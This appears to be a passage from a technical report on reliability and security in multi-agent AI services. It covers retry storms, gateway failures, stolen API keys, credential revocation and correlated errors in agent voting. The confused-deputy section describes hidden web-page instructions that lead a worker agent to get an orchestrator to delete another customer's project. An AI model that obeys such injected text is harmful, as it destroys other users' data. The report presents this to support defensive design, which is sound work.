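Suppose a provider can complete 100 calls a minute, in order of arrival, and its customers start 80 new calls a minute. Customers give up on an attempt after one minute and try each call up to four times. The provider then freezes for ten minutes but still accepts calls into its queue. From the fourth minute on, 320 attempts arrive every minute, and by the end of the freeze the queue holds 2,720 attempts.

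When the provider recovers, it needs 27 minutes to work through that queue, and callers give up before it reaches their attempts. Because nobody is getting an answer, 320 new attempts keep arriving each minute, although the underlying demand is still only 80 calls a minute. The provider runs at full speed, but its answers arrive too late to be used. Without retries, the queue would have held 800 calls, and new calls would have started succeeding again after about 35 minutes without engineers intervening.

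With the retries, engineers have to step in, both to empty the queue and to limit incoming attempts. Otherwise, the next minute's 320 attempts would soon fill it again.

AWS's engineers had to do both in October 2025. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, which it renews every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When it came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no set procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m., they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the program's machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database had recovered.

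The backlog then spread to the system that sends network settings to new machines, and that system didn't catch up until 10:36 a.m. Meanwhile, automatic health checks tested new machines before their settings arrived, and the results alternated between failing and passing. The checks took so much healthy capacity out of service that the engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. This was the reverse of a gray failure, since working components failed their health checks.

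A Google outage on 12 June 2025 also continued after the fix. Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check quotas and policies. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that a new policy contained blank fields and that its systems copied the policy worldwide within seconds. Service Control couldn't process the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. The faulty code had an off switch but no error handling, according to the copy of Google's report on Ventrata's status page.

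Google's fix went out after about 40 minutes. But as the systems restarted, they overloaded the infrastructure they depended on, and Google took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve this by slowing the restarts and redirecting traffic. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's admission that Service Control lacked the random delays that would have prevented the overload. Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Agent Assist* includes this outage, so it affected at least one AI product.

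### Failures inside gateways

A gateway that connects agents to several model providers can switch to another when one fails. If the gateway is up 99.9% of the time and two independent providers are each up 99.5%, calls fail for about nine hours a year, compared with 44 hours for a single provider without a gateway. Nearly all of the nine hours come from outages of the gateway, which is now the single point of failure.

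In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe five ways in which such gateways fail. To test one of these, the retry storm, they ran 100 agents in parallel against a mock provider that returned a brief error. The agents all waited the same fixed interval and retried at the same moment, which used up the rate limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently.

Another problem appeared when the gateway switched providers and had to send each conversation's history to the backup model. With five conversations at once, nearly all continued correctly, but with a hundred, only about 28% did, because pieces of other conversations had been mixed into the histories. Every call still reported success. An operator who had tested the switch only under light load would have missed the problem.

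The remaining three come from public bug reports about LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. In one, the gateway gave two tool calls the same number, so the receiving program merged them into one malformed call. In another, the gateway counted calls in progress but did not subtract those that ended in errors. Once the count reached the limit, it rejected every new call, even though none was running. In the third, a slow operation blocked the whole gateway while it waited.

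The catalogue is a useful checklist but weak evidence about which failures are common. It has five entries, and the two from Pandey and Singh's own work came from their test software running against mock providers. It is also inconsistent about the cause of the fifth failure, which is a database query during a health check in the main text but an image download in the appendix. Pandey and Singh mainly conclude that the most severe failures are silent ones, which report success while corrupting the work. This is plausible and fits what happens when a false note spreads, but it rests on two cases and no measurement of harm.

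### When the owner withdraws a service

A provider can retire a model, suspend an account or switch off a feature such as tool use while its machines are working normally. In the formula for the research service, P falls to zero for one customer and stays at one for everyone else, so the provider's public status page may show nothing wrong. Mean time to repair, which the availability formula uses, has no meaning if the provider doesn't intend to restore access.

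Withdrawal can also be partial and temporary. During the October outage, AWS was short of capacity for Lambda, its service for running small programs on demand, so it slowed background jobs to serve callers waiting for an immediate answer. Agents running unattended overnight would probably be among the first jobs a provider slows.

With a month's notice, the operator can test a replacement model on old questions and rewrite the agents' instructions. Without notice, the agents may switch to a model that nobody has tried in their roles. The new model may, for example, write assignments in a different format, and such mismatches already cause problems in agent systems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) studied 944 problems reported in 21 projects and found tool integration among the most frequent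 causes. In one example, a managing agent passed on a structured record where the receiving program expected plain text.

Switching to a competitor is sensible if a provider retires a model to save money, but it defeats the purpose of a suspension meant to stop harmful agents.

Automation can undo a deliberate block that everyone involved wants to keep. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration disrupted an internal OpenAI authentication service, affecting ChatGPT, the API and Codex. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers removed the configuration, but a bug in the deployment system prevented them from blocking it properly. An automated process restored it, causing a second outage about an hour and a half after the first had ended. A gateway can avoid a similar mistake if it treats a suspended account differently from a timeout and lets a person decide whether to switch.

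### Backoff, circuit breakers and load shedding

The simplest remedy for a retry storm is to spread the retries out. With exponential backoff, a caller waits up to one second before its first retry, up to two before the next, then up to four, then up to eight. It picks a random moment within each period so that a hundred agents don't all retry at once.

Backoff takes time and can't create capacity. The script that Pandey and Singh published for their retry storm uses a mock provider that accepts fifteen requests a minute, so a hundred agents need more than six minutes to get one call through each, however well they space their attempts. Backoff also wouldn't unfreeze the provider in the earlier example, because each failed call would still lead to four attempts, only later. Capping the total number of retries would help more. If callers could make only one retry for every ten new calls, 88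 attempts would arrive each minute, below the provider's capacity, and the queue would slowly drain.

Retrying an action is riskier than retrying a request for information. If a booking tool reserves a seat but its reply gets lost, a second attempt may reserve another seat. The agent can give each request a unique number, but this helps only if the tool checks for duplicates.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. After a set number of failures, the breaker opens and callers get an immediate error instead of waiting. After a pause, it lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes and traffic resumes. Breakers reduce the load on a failing service, but they also refuse some calls that would have succeeded, and a very sensitive breaker can turn a few seconds of failures into minutes of downtime.

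Closing a breaker can itself cause failures. In March 2026, a breaker on the system that assigns computing capacity to OpenAI's models was holding back changes, while automated programs kept queuing new ones based on outdated information. OpenAI (2026) reported that when the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many of the programs that run models out of service. API calls failed at a higher rate for about 30 minutes.

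On 10 February 2026, one group of OpenAI's models had less capacity than expected and couldn't keep up with demand. OpenAI turned on load shedding, which refuses some requests so that the rest succeed, and switched off some retries so they wouldn't add to the overload.

For agents, it matters which requests the provider refuses. A report in the research service may take forty model calls. If the provider refuses 10% of calls at random and the agents don't retry, only 1.5% of reports finish (0.9⁴⁰). If each call gets up to four attempts, 99.6% finish and traffic rises by about 11%, so switching off retries entirely can be a mistake when the overload is mild. If the provider can't handle the extra traffic, the operator could refuse 10% of reports before they start, which could let the other 90% finish. The provider usually can't do this because it receives separate calls and can't tell which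 belong to a nearly finished report.

### Cells and fallback models

Engineers can also divide a service into cells, which are complete copies that each serve some of the customers. A fault or an overload in one cell doesn't affect the others, but cells can't share spare capacity. If the four gateways, each running at 70% of capacity, share all the calls, they can handle the loss of one. In two cells of two, the loss of one gateway pushes its partner to 140%, and half the customers lose service. If two gateways in the same cell fail, the other cell keeps working, whereas a shared group that lost two would fail completely. In a system this small, cells are therefore a poor defence against single crashes but a better one against a bad update or a flood of retries, which would otherwise spread to every gateway.

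Cell-based designs fail if the cells still share something. Google ran Service Control separately in each region, but copied the faulty policy to all of them within seconds. In the AWS outage, customers of the Redshift data service in every region could not run queries with a common type of login, because a defect made Redshift check those logins through Northern Virginia.

A fallback model from a second provider can take over if the first provider fails, unless both fail together. The operator has to pay for and test two sets of instructions, and the second provider needs enough spare capacity for the sudden extra load. A fallback also needs a reliable signal to start. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers instead, so the bypass didn't activate, and the site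 locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

### Rerouting around failed tools

Tools are often easier to replace than models, because several can do the same narrow job. Bholani's router replaces failed tools automatically. It stores the tools as a graph, with a weight on each step between them, and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. To give a customer a refund, it might look up the order, pay through Stripe and confirm by email, for a total weight of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, the router sets the weights for using them to infinity and recalculates. It then pays through another company, Razorpay, and confirms by text message, for a total weight of 6. The router calls the language model only if no route is left.

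Across Bholani's nineteen scenarios, the router handled every case correctly with nine model calls in total, while the ReAct agent needed 123 to do the same. A workflow with backup steps coded in advance got sixteen right. In the other three, several tools failed together and the workflow skipped a step without reporting an error. In one of them, a customer received a refund but no message about it.

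These results confirm that the routing logic works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work in practice, because all the tools were mocks, the monitors that detected failures never made mistakes, and no tool was slow or returned wrong data. Some of the savings may also come from doing less work. In the content-moderation scenarios, the router used two tools even when nothing had failed, while the ReAct agent used six. The shortest route to a decision includes only one check, and a moderation team may want several.

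Bholani tested only one agent and leaves coordination between agents to future work. If a hundred agents used the same map, they would all pick the same lowest-cost backup at the same moment and could overload it, just as the failed gateways overload their neighbours. Bholani proposes raising a tool's cost as it slows down or nears its rate limit, which could spread the agents over several backups, but tested only fixed costs.

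## Shared credentials: theft and revocation

An agent can switch a refund from Stripe to Razorpay only if it has a credential that Razorpay accepts. Nearly every call to an outside service carries a credential, which the service uses to identify the caller. The research service's thirteen agents all use the same API key, so the model provider can't distinguish worker 3 from worker 9, or either of them from someone who has stolen the key.

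An outsider who steals a shared key gains the agents' access without taking it from them, so at first nothing appears to be wrong. Revoking the key removes that access from every agent that uses it at once. Revocation is also the usual response to theft, so an operator often has to cut off its own agents' access to stop the thief.

### Keys, tokens and service accounts

An API key works like a password for a program. It usually stays valid until someone revokes it, and anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere unless the owner has restricted it.

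A delegated token lets one application act on a user's behalf in another without knowing the user's password. When someone clicks "allow" so that a scheduling agent can read their calendar, the calendar service issues the agent an access token, usually under the OAuth standard. The access token may expire within an hour, but it often comes with a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months.

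A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. An administrator gives the account permissions, and the program proves its identity with a key or a short-lived token. The operator can replace a leaked key and keep the account, or disable the account and cut off every program that uses it.

Delegated tokens create easily forgotten links between companies. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) reports that attackers reached the cloud platform Vercel in April 2026 using an employee's credentials, obtained through the OAuth app of the AI company Context.ai. IT Brew compares this with the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, in which attackers used tokens to access customers' Salesforce data. Ted Shorter of the security company Keyfactor blames the long-lived keys that connect such products, calling the keys "fixed passwords".

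### Scope and reach

A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits, and its lifetime is how long it works. Its reach is everything a holder can eventually access with it, including through other credentials found along the way. An administrator can read the scope in the settings, but the reach usually isn't written down.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had given Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, a key with read-only access to one storage area. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes what happened after Fireworks exposed the key. An attacker copied records of coding sessions from the storage area, and some of the records contained other credentials. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's business tools, which held more credentials that users had sent to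 customer support. On 29 October 2026, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. An audit of the first key's permissions would not have shown that an attacker could use it to reach these other systems.

Agents make this kind of chain more likely because their working text may contain credentials, and that text is stored and passed around. Security researcher HD Moore tested how often outsiders obtain such credentials by placing unique test credentials in nearly two million requests to AI services. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says attackers reused hundreds of his test AWS keys, some within hours. Moore had sent each secret only once, to one provider, and concluded that at least three hosting providers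 showed signs of compromise.

An operator can reduce this risk by having the harness attach the key after the model writes its call, so the key never enters the model's text. This wouldn't protect a key that a user pastes into the conversation.

### What thieves do with a model key

A stolen model key is valuable even if it gives no access to private data, because the thief can sell the model calls. Security companies call this LLMJacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises research by Google on one resale service, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models. A thief who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably caused by victims revoking their keys.

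Theft can also cause an outage before anyone revokes the key. The research service's account allows 60 calls a minute, and its agents need 52. If a thief makes another 444 calls a minute and the provider accepts calls at random up to the limit, only about six of the agents' 52 calls get through. The operator sees the same "too many requests" errors as when a worker gets stuck in a loop. In another case that Help Net Security reports, resellers used up a company's quotas to serve their own customers.

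A higher limit would leave room for the agents but allow the thief to spend more. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker started with a long-term access key that was initially blocked from using AI models, but obtained temporary credentials and higher permissions. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling limited the rest. An alert that arrives with the daily bill is of little use against an attack this fast.

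### The breaches of October 2026

Many operators store their agents' keys with a hosting platform as environment variables, which are settings the platform passes to a program. A break-in at one platform can therefore expose the keys of thousands of customers. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Wiz, the security company where Read and McCarthy work, kept adding to the list. The news site Infobae reported at least 14 platforms by early November, and iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* later put the number at 15.

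One of them was OpenCode, which makes software for running coding agents. Its Console service let teams share access to models without showing each member the provider's keys. This protected the keys from careless team members but put them all in one place. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenCode found that someone had accessed an old system it was shutting down. The incident affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed their keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some users then reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

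The losses at Railway, which hosts applications, were larger. An intruder decrypted the stored variables of up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, about 100,000 of them, and searched for names that looked like AI provider keys. Railway estimates the unauthorised use at $740,000. iTnews reports that AWS and Google have begun refunding victims, but that OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, is enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway has promised to cover the charges that providers won't refund.

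Wiz traced two companies' keys after thieves took them from one of the platforms. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single call within 30 minutes, and heavy use followed days later.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
| Start of heavy use | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| Calls during heavy use | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
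| Successful calls | About 90% | More than a million |

According to Infobae, the first key also received between 14 and 120 calls a day before attackers began using it in earnest, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. An operator watching for unfamiliar callers might have caught the theft then, but one watching only for high bills would have missed it. Two keys are too few to establish a typical delay, though, and Moore's test keys show that serious use can start on the first day.

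It isn't known whether one group was behind these breaches. Wiz found no vulnerability common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single attacker. The same version of one program had examined both traced keys, but several thieves could use the same program or sell to the same buyer. Fireworks, OpenCode and the developer of the coding tool Warp each reported signs of a swarm of automated agents, which suggests similar methods but not necessarily the same attackers. Railway said its intruder used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but did not publish the evidence.

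### One key or thirteen

The research service could give each agent its own key. If a thief took worker 3's key, the operator could use the provider's records to identify the key behind the strange calls and revoke it while the other keys kept working. The service needs only eight workers to produce reports, so it could lose four workers' keys at once and still produce them.

| | One shared key | Thirteen separate keys |
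|---|---|---|
| Agents that stop when the operator revokes one stolen key | 13 | 1 |
| Effect on the service | It stops | It continues, unless the key was the orchestrator's |
| Keys to replace if a thief copies the whole key store | 1 | 13 |
| Revocations needed to stop every agent | 1 | 13 |

Separate keys are better if one agent leaks its key, but they don't help when a thief breaks into the place where the operator keeps all thirteen. Most of the October breaches were break-ins of this kind. To benefit from separate keys, the operator also has to store them separately, for example by letting each worker's machine fetch only its own.

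Giving each agent separate credentials adds a lot of work. If the notes store and both search tools also require credentials, the service has four credentials with sharing and 50 without it, because the orchestrator needs two and each of the twelve workers needs four. Replacing each one every 90 days then means about 200 replacements a year instead of 16, and each is a chance to install the wrong key or miss an expiry date. However, a mistake with a separate key usually stops only one worker, while a mistake with the shared model key stops all thirteen agents.

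Separate keys don't automatically have separate limits, because providers often count usage per account. A thief with worker 3's key could still use up every other agent's allowance. The operator therefore needs the provider to enforce a cap on each key or group of keys. With a daily budget of $650, each of the thirteen agents could have a cap of $50. A thief with one key could then spend at most $50 a day and stop only one agent. But a worker with an unusually hard question would also stop at $50, even if the other workers had spent almost nothing.

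Developer accounts can carry high spending limits and broad permissions because companies want their staff to experiment, according to Raj Shastrakar of the security group Unit 42, quoted in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*.

### Replace first or revoke first

Suppose someone has stolen the shared key, and it takes 45 minutes to install a new one on all thirteen agents. If the operator revokes the old key first, the thief loses access immediately but the service is down for 45 minutes. If the operator installs the new key first, customers notice nothing, but the thief keeps access for another 45 minutes.

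The cost of those minutes depends on how fast the thief uses the credentials. At the rate seen at the first company in Wiz's data, a thief would make 20,000 calls. Wiz put the two companies' combined usage at more than $100,000 for about 2.5 million calls, or roughly four cents each, so the delay would cost about $800. At the rate of the thief who supplied Jet Night, it would cost about $90,000.

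The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's customers to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, and then to test that providers rejected the old keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Creating the replacement first is sensible for a key that can only buy model calls under a spending cap. But 45 minutes is long enough for someone to do permanent damage with a key that can delete records or read customers' files, so it is usually better to revoke that key first and accept an outage.

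If the provider allows it, the operator can avoid this choice by lowering the old key's spending limit, or restricting it to the service's own network addresses, while installing the new one. The best preparation is to make replacement fast. If every agent fetches its key from one place each minute, instead of reading it once at startup, replacement takes about one minute instead of 45.

Victims often replace far more than the stolen credential, because they don't know what the thief saw. After the Vercel breach, Pipeboard, an advertising software company and Vercel customer, replaced keys for its website, its links to Meta and Google, its reporting system and the servers that give AI agents access to its tools. Pipeboard's *Security Update* (2026) says it did this even though Vercel had confirmed that sensitive, encrypted credentials were not exposed.

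Customers can also face weeks of disruption after the provider has dealt with the intruder. In November 2026, an attacker used a stolen login to enter Rackspace Spot, a service for renting cloud computers. Rackspace revoked the affected tokens and told customers to issue new ones and replace any credentials stored on their machines. A few days later, it announced that it would close the service and gave customers until 8 December to leave, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026) reports that after an attack on Acquia, another cloud company, customers still had to replace security keys and reconnect the services that publish their software once the main tools were working again. AI agents that rely on such platforms would need the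 same repairs, though neither case is specifically about agents.

### Stolen keys that still work

Organisations don't always revoke all their stolen credentials. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner used by the makers of the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM's automated system downloaded the altered scanner without verifying it. The attackers collected cloud keys, AI provider keys and other credentials belonging to more than 2,500 organisations, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), which relays a report by TechRadar. Almost five months later, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys were still valid, although affected organisations had said they had replaced them all.

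This account is second-hand and gives no figure for how many keys still worked. But as the security company CloudSEK points out in Business Standard, a harmful software package can disappear within minutes, while copied credentials stay usable for weeks or months until someone replaces them. To know which keys to replace, a company has to know which of its programs ran the package.

Fireworks warned customers that deleting a key from a hosting platform doesn't cancel it at the provider that issued it. A thief with a copy can keep using it until the customer revokes it at the provider too.

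Even proper revocation may be too late if the thief has already used the key to create other ways in. In Moore's experiment, attackers added their own users to the test accounts. Help Net Security describes a hidden account that intruders disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. If an intruder's new account can read the key store, the intruder can get the replacement keys as soon as they are stored there. After revoking a stolen key, an operator therefore needs to look for accounts, keys and permissions created since the theft.

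Zeabur, another hosting platform on Wiz's list, may have suffered from this kind of incomplete repair. Attackers broke in twice, in August and October 2026, and Zeabur says credentials stolen in the first breach may have enabled the second. The October breach affected more than 3.2 million records of environment variables, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Zeabur then announced that it would close by the end of the year, so its customers had to replace their keys and move their software at the same time.

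### Confused deputies

An attacker can misuse a credential without stealing it. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The standard example is a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the file as the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

Suppose that workers in the research service can read and add notes but only the orchestrator can delete them. A worker opens a web page containing hidden instructions to delete another customer's project. It can't do this itself, so it reports that the deletion is necessary, and the orchestrator carries it out. Every credential is used within its scope, but the worker has in effect used the orchestrator's permissions by sending it a message. An operator therefore has to check which agents can message which others,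 as well as who holds which key.

One remedy is to limit each action to what the original requester was allowed to do. Let A₀ be the set of actions that the customer may take, and let Rₖ be the set that the system permits for the agent at step k. The authority that reaches that agent is

$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap R_k$$

where the symbol ∩ means the actions that both sets contain. Authority can shrink at each step but can't grow. If the customer may read and change only project 17, and the orchestrator may read, change and delete any project, a request on the customer's behalf can still only read and change project 17. The deletion of another project fails, whatever the worker reports.

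The rule doesn't distinguish good instructions from bad ones. The hidden text could still cause the worker to fill project 17 with false notes, because the customer has permission to change that project's notes.

Restricting a credential to one purpose also depends on every service checking that purpose. At Railway, the intruder first took a credential intended for build tasks, such as uploading packaged software. An internal system didn't enforce that limit. It accepted the credential as proof that the caller was trusted and exposed a copy of Railway's source code. With the code, the intruder found another configuration error and reached a machine whose credential could decrypt customers' variables.

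For actions that are hard to undo, the operator can require fresh approval each time from a person or a separate program with its own rules. Deleting a project would then need approval even if the orchestrator's token allowed deletion. But a person who gets too many requests will fall behind or stop reading them carefully. If one person supervises fifty agents and each agent needs one two-minute approval an hour, each hour's approvals take 100 minutes.

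### An identity for each agent

Narrowing authority step by step requires services to identify which agent is calling and on whose behalf. A shared API key can't provide this information. Each agent needs its own identity, which it can use to obtain short-lived tokens for particular tasks. For example, Worker 3 might receive a token that lets it search project 17 and add notes to it for the next hour.

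Since 2020, an OAuth extension called token exchange has let programs swap one token for another and record who is acting for whom. The issuer decides whether the new token grants less access than the old one. If a token passes through several agents, the record can list them all, but under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the current agent and the party it acts for. Earlier agents are listed only for information. The record is therefore more useful for investigating a long chain of delegation than for controlling one.

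Reid and colleagues say the controls in their report depend on closing several gaps, including one in agent identity standards. The problem is harder when agents belong to different organisations. Within one company, an operator can disable any agent's identity. If an agent belongs to a supplier, the operator can withdraw the access it granted but can't stop the agent from using its other credentials. Reid and colleagues call this a loss of "unilateral reach" and expect organisations to need shared rules to compensate.

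Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works, even if nobody notices the theft. A token that lasts an hour could have passed the first test in Wiz's two cases, but it would have expired by the fourth day. This protection is lost if the thief also takes the refresh token, as the attackers could have done at Rackspace Spot. An agent's means of getting new tokens therefore needs stronger protection than the tokens, such as a restriction to that agent's machine.

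### When the identity service fails

If the research service replaces its API key with an identity service that issues these tokens, the identity service becomes a new single point of failure, because no agent can renew its access without it.

The lifetime of the tokens determines how long the agents can keep working without the identity service. Suppose tokens last an hour, and each agent renews its token halfway through, at a different moment from the others. When the identity service fails, every token has between 30 and 60 minutes left, so none expires in the first half hour. After 40 minutes, about a third have expired, which leaves eight workers, just enough to continue. The system stops soon after that, or earlier if the orchestrator's token is one of the first to expire.

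If tokens lasted twelve hours, all the agents could keep running for at least six hours during an outage, but a thief could use a stolen token for up to twelve. The thief who supplied Jet Night spent nearly a million dollars in less than eight hours.

Revocation involves a similar choice. Some services check a token's digital signature without contacting the issuer. They keep working when the issuer is down, but may accept a revoked token until it expires. Others check with the issuer on every call, so revocation takes effect immediately, but every agent stops as soon as the issuer goes down. An operator could use signature checks alone for searches and check with the issuer for deletions.

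A fault in checking identities can look like revocation. During an OpenAI outage in September 2026, ChatGPT and Codex users reported an error saying that their API key was incorrect, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI down*. One user still got the error after updating and resetting the software, and another after logging in again. The OpenAI status message quoted in the article acknowledged the errors but gave no cause, so it isn't certain that the identity service was at fault. An operator who sees this error on every agent at once should check the provider's status page before replacing any keys. If the identity service is down, it may be unable to issue new keys, and an operator who has already revoked the old ones will have no working keys when it recovers.

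## Redundancy and failures with a common cause

Having a second identity service, a second model provider or an extra worker can protect a system against losing one. This is redundancy, which means having more components than the job needs so that some can fail, as with the research service's four spare workers. Diversity is redundancy with components that differ, so that one cause is less likely to make them all fail. A second model provider would add diversity, but a thirteenth worker running on the same model would not.

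Redundancy works well if each copy works most of the time, the copies fail independently, and something notices a failed copy or outvotes it. Independence is a fair assumption for hardware that wears out. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, it doesn't automatically hold for software, whose faults are design mistakes. Every copy of a program has the same mistakes from the start.

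### A vote among five agents

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and they err independently. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a blind spot that all five share, perhaps a popular misconception in their training data. On 10% of questions, all five are wrong together. On the other 90%, each errs independently 11.1% of the time, which keeps its total at 20%. A majority is wrong on about 1.2% of those questions, so the group's error rate is

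$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0115 \approx 0.11$$

| Agents voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

No number of extra agents can push the last column below 10%.

Voting increases errors when agents are usually wrong. If each of the five errs 60% of the time, the majority errs 68% of the time. An agent with a good average can still be usually wrong on hard questions. Suppose three quarters of questions are easy, and agents err on 5% of attempts at those and 65% of attempts at the rest. Their average error rate is again 20%. A vote of five nearly eliminates mistakes on the easy questions but raises the error rate on the hard ones to 76%, so the overall rate falls only from 20% to 19%. This happens even if the agents never communicate and err independently on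 any given question. An operator therefore can't tell from average accuracy alone whether a vote will help.

Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because agents that are wrong may give different answers. If two of five agents give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right answer gets the most votes. This happens less often when wrong agents tend to pick the same answer.

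### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers make the same split between shared and separate failures for equipment. In the beta-factor model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that strike its twin at the same time. (It has nothing to do with the β for spreading claims.) If each of two components is down a fraction Q of the time, both are down for roughly

$$Q_{\text{both}} \approx \beta Q + \bigl((1-\beta)\,Q\bigr)^2$$

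If two model providers are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once 0.0025% of the time, or 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from failures they share, both are down about 0.05% of the time, or 4.6 hours a year. Shared failures cause almost all of that downtime, so adding a third provider with the same shared failures would reduce it by only about 11 minutes a year.

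The second provider is still worth paying for, since it cuts annual downtime from 44 hours to 4.6. The research service as a whole then loses about 68 hours a year instead of 107, compared with 64 if the providers were fully independent. It would be a mistake to promise customers 13 minutes of provider downtime a year, because that figure assumes the providers fail independently.

β is hard to choose. Two providers with a β of 0.1 might be down together once or twice a year, so an operator has few events to estimate it from and has to rely mostly on judgement. The model also assumes that a shared failure hits every copy, so it doesn't describe a faulty update that reaches seven of the twelve workers.

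### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority's output is used. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, told not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

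Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at both universities made the shared ones. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that voting is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment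 anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the most common mistake, which was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Using different agent products did not reliably prevent shared failures. The researchers could compare failure patterns for 158 pairs of programs from different products, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

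Voting still helped, but as in the blind-spot arithmetic, it removed isolated mistakes and left shared ones. A single program failed 387 times per million on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, though, and voting easily removes such an outlier. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but at least one group in twenty failed about that often, presumably because two of its members shared the circle mistake.

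### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models that agents use to answer questions also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The 60% figure comes only from the smaller set, though Reid and colleagues quote it as covering all of the more than 350 models.

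Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The reason for the agreement makes no difference to an operator who is counting votes.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An operator who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models whose errors overlap more than the operator expects.

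Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among models that judge other models' work. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that judges always err together. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

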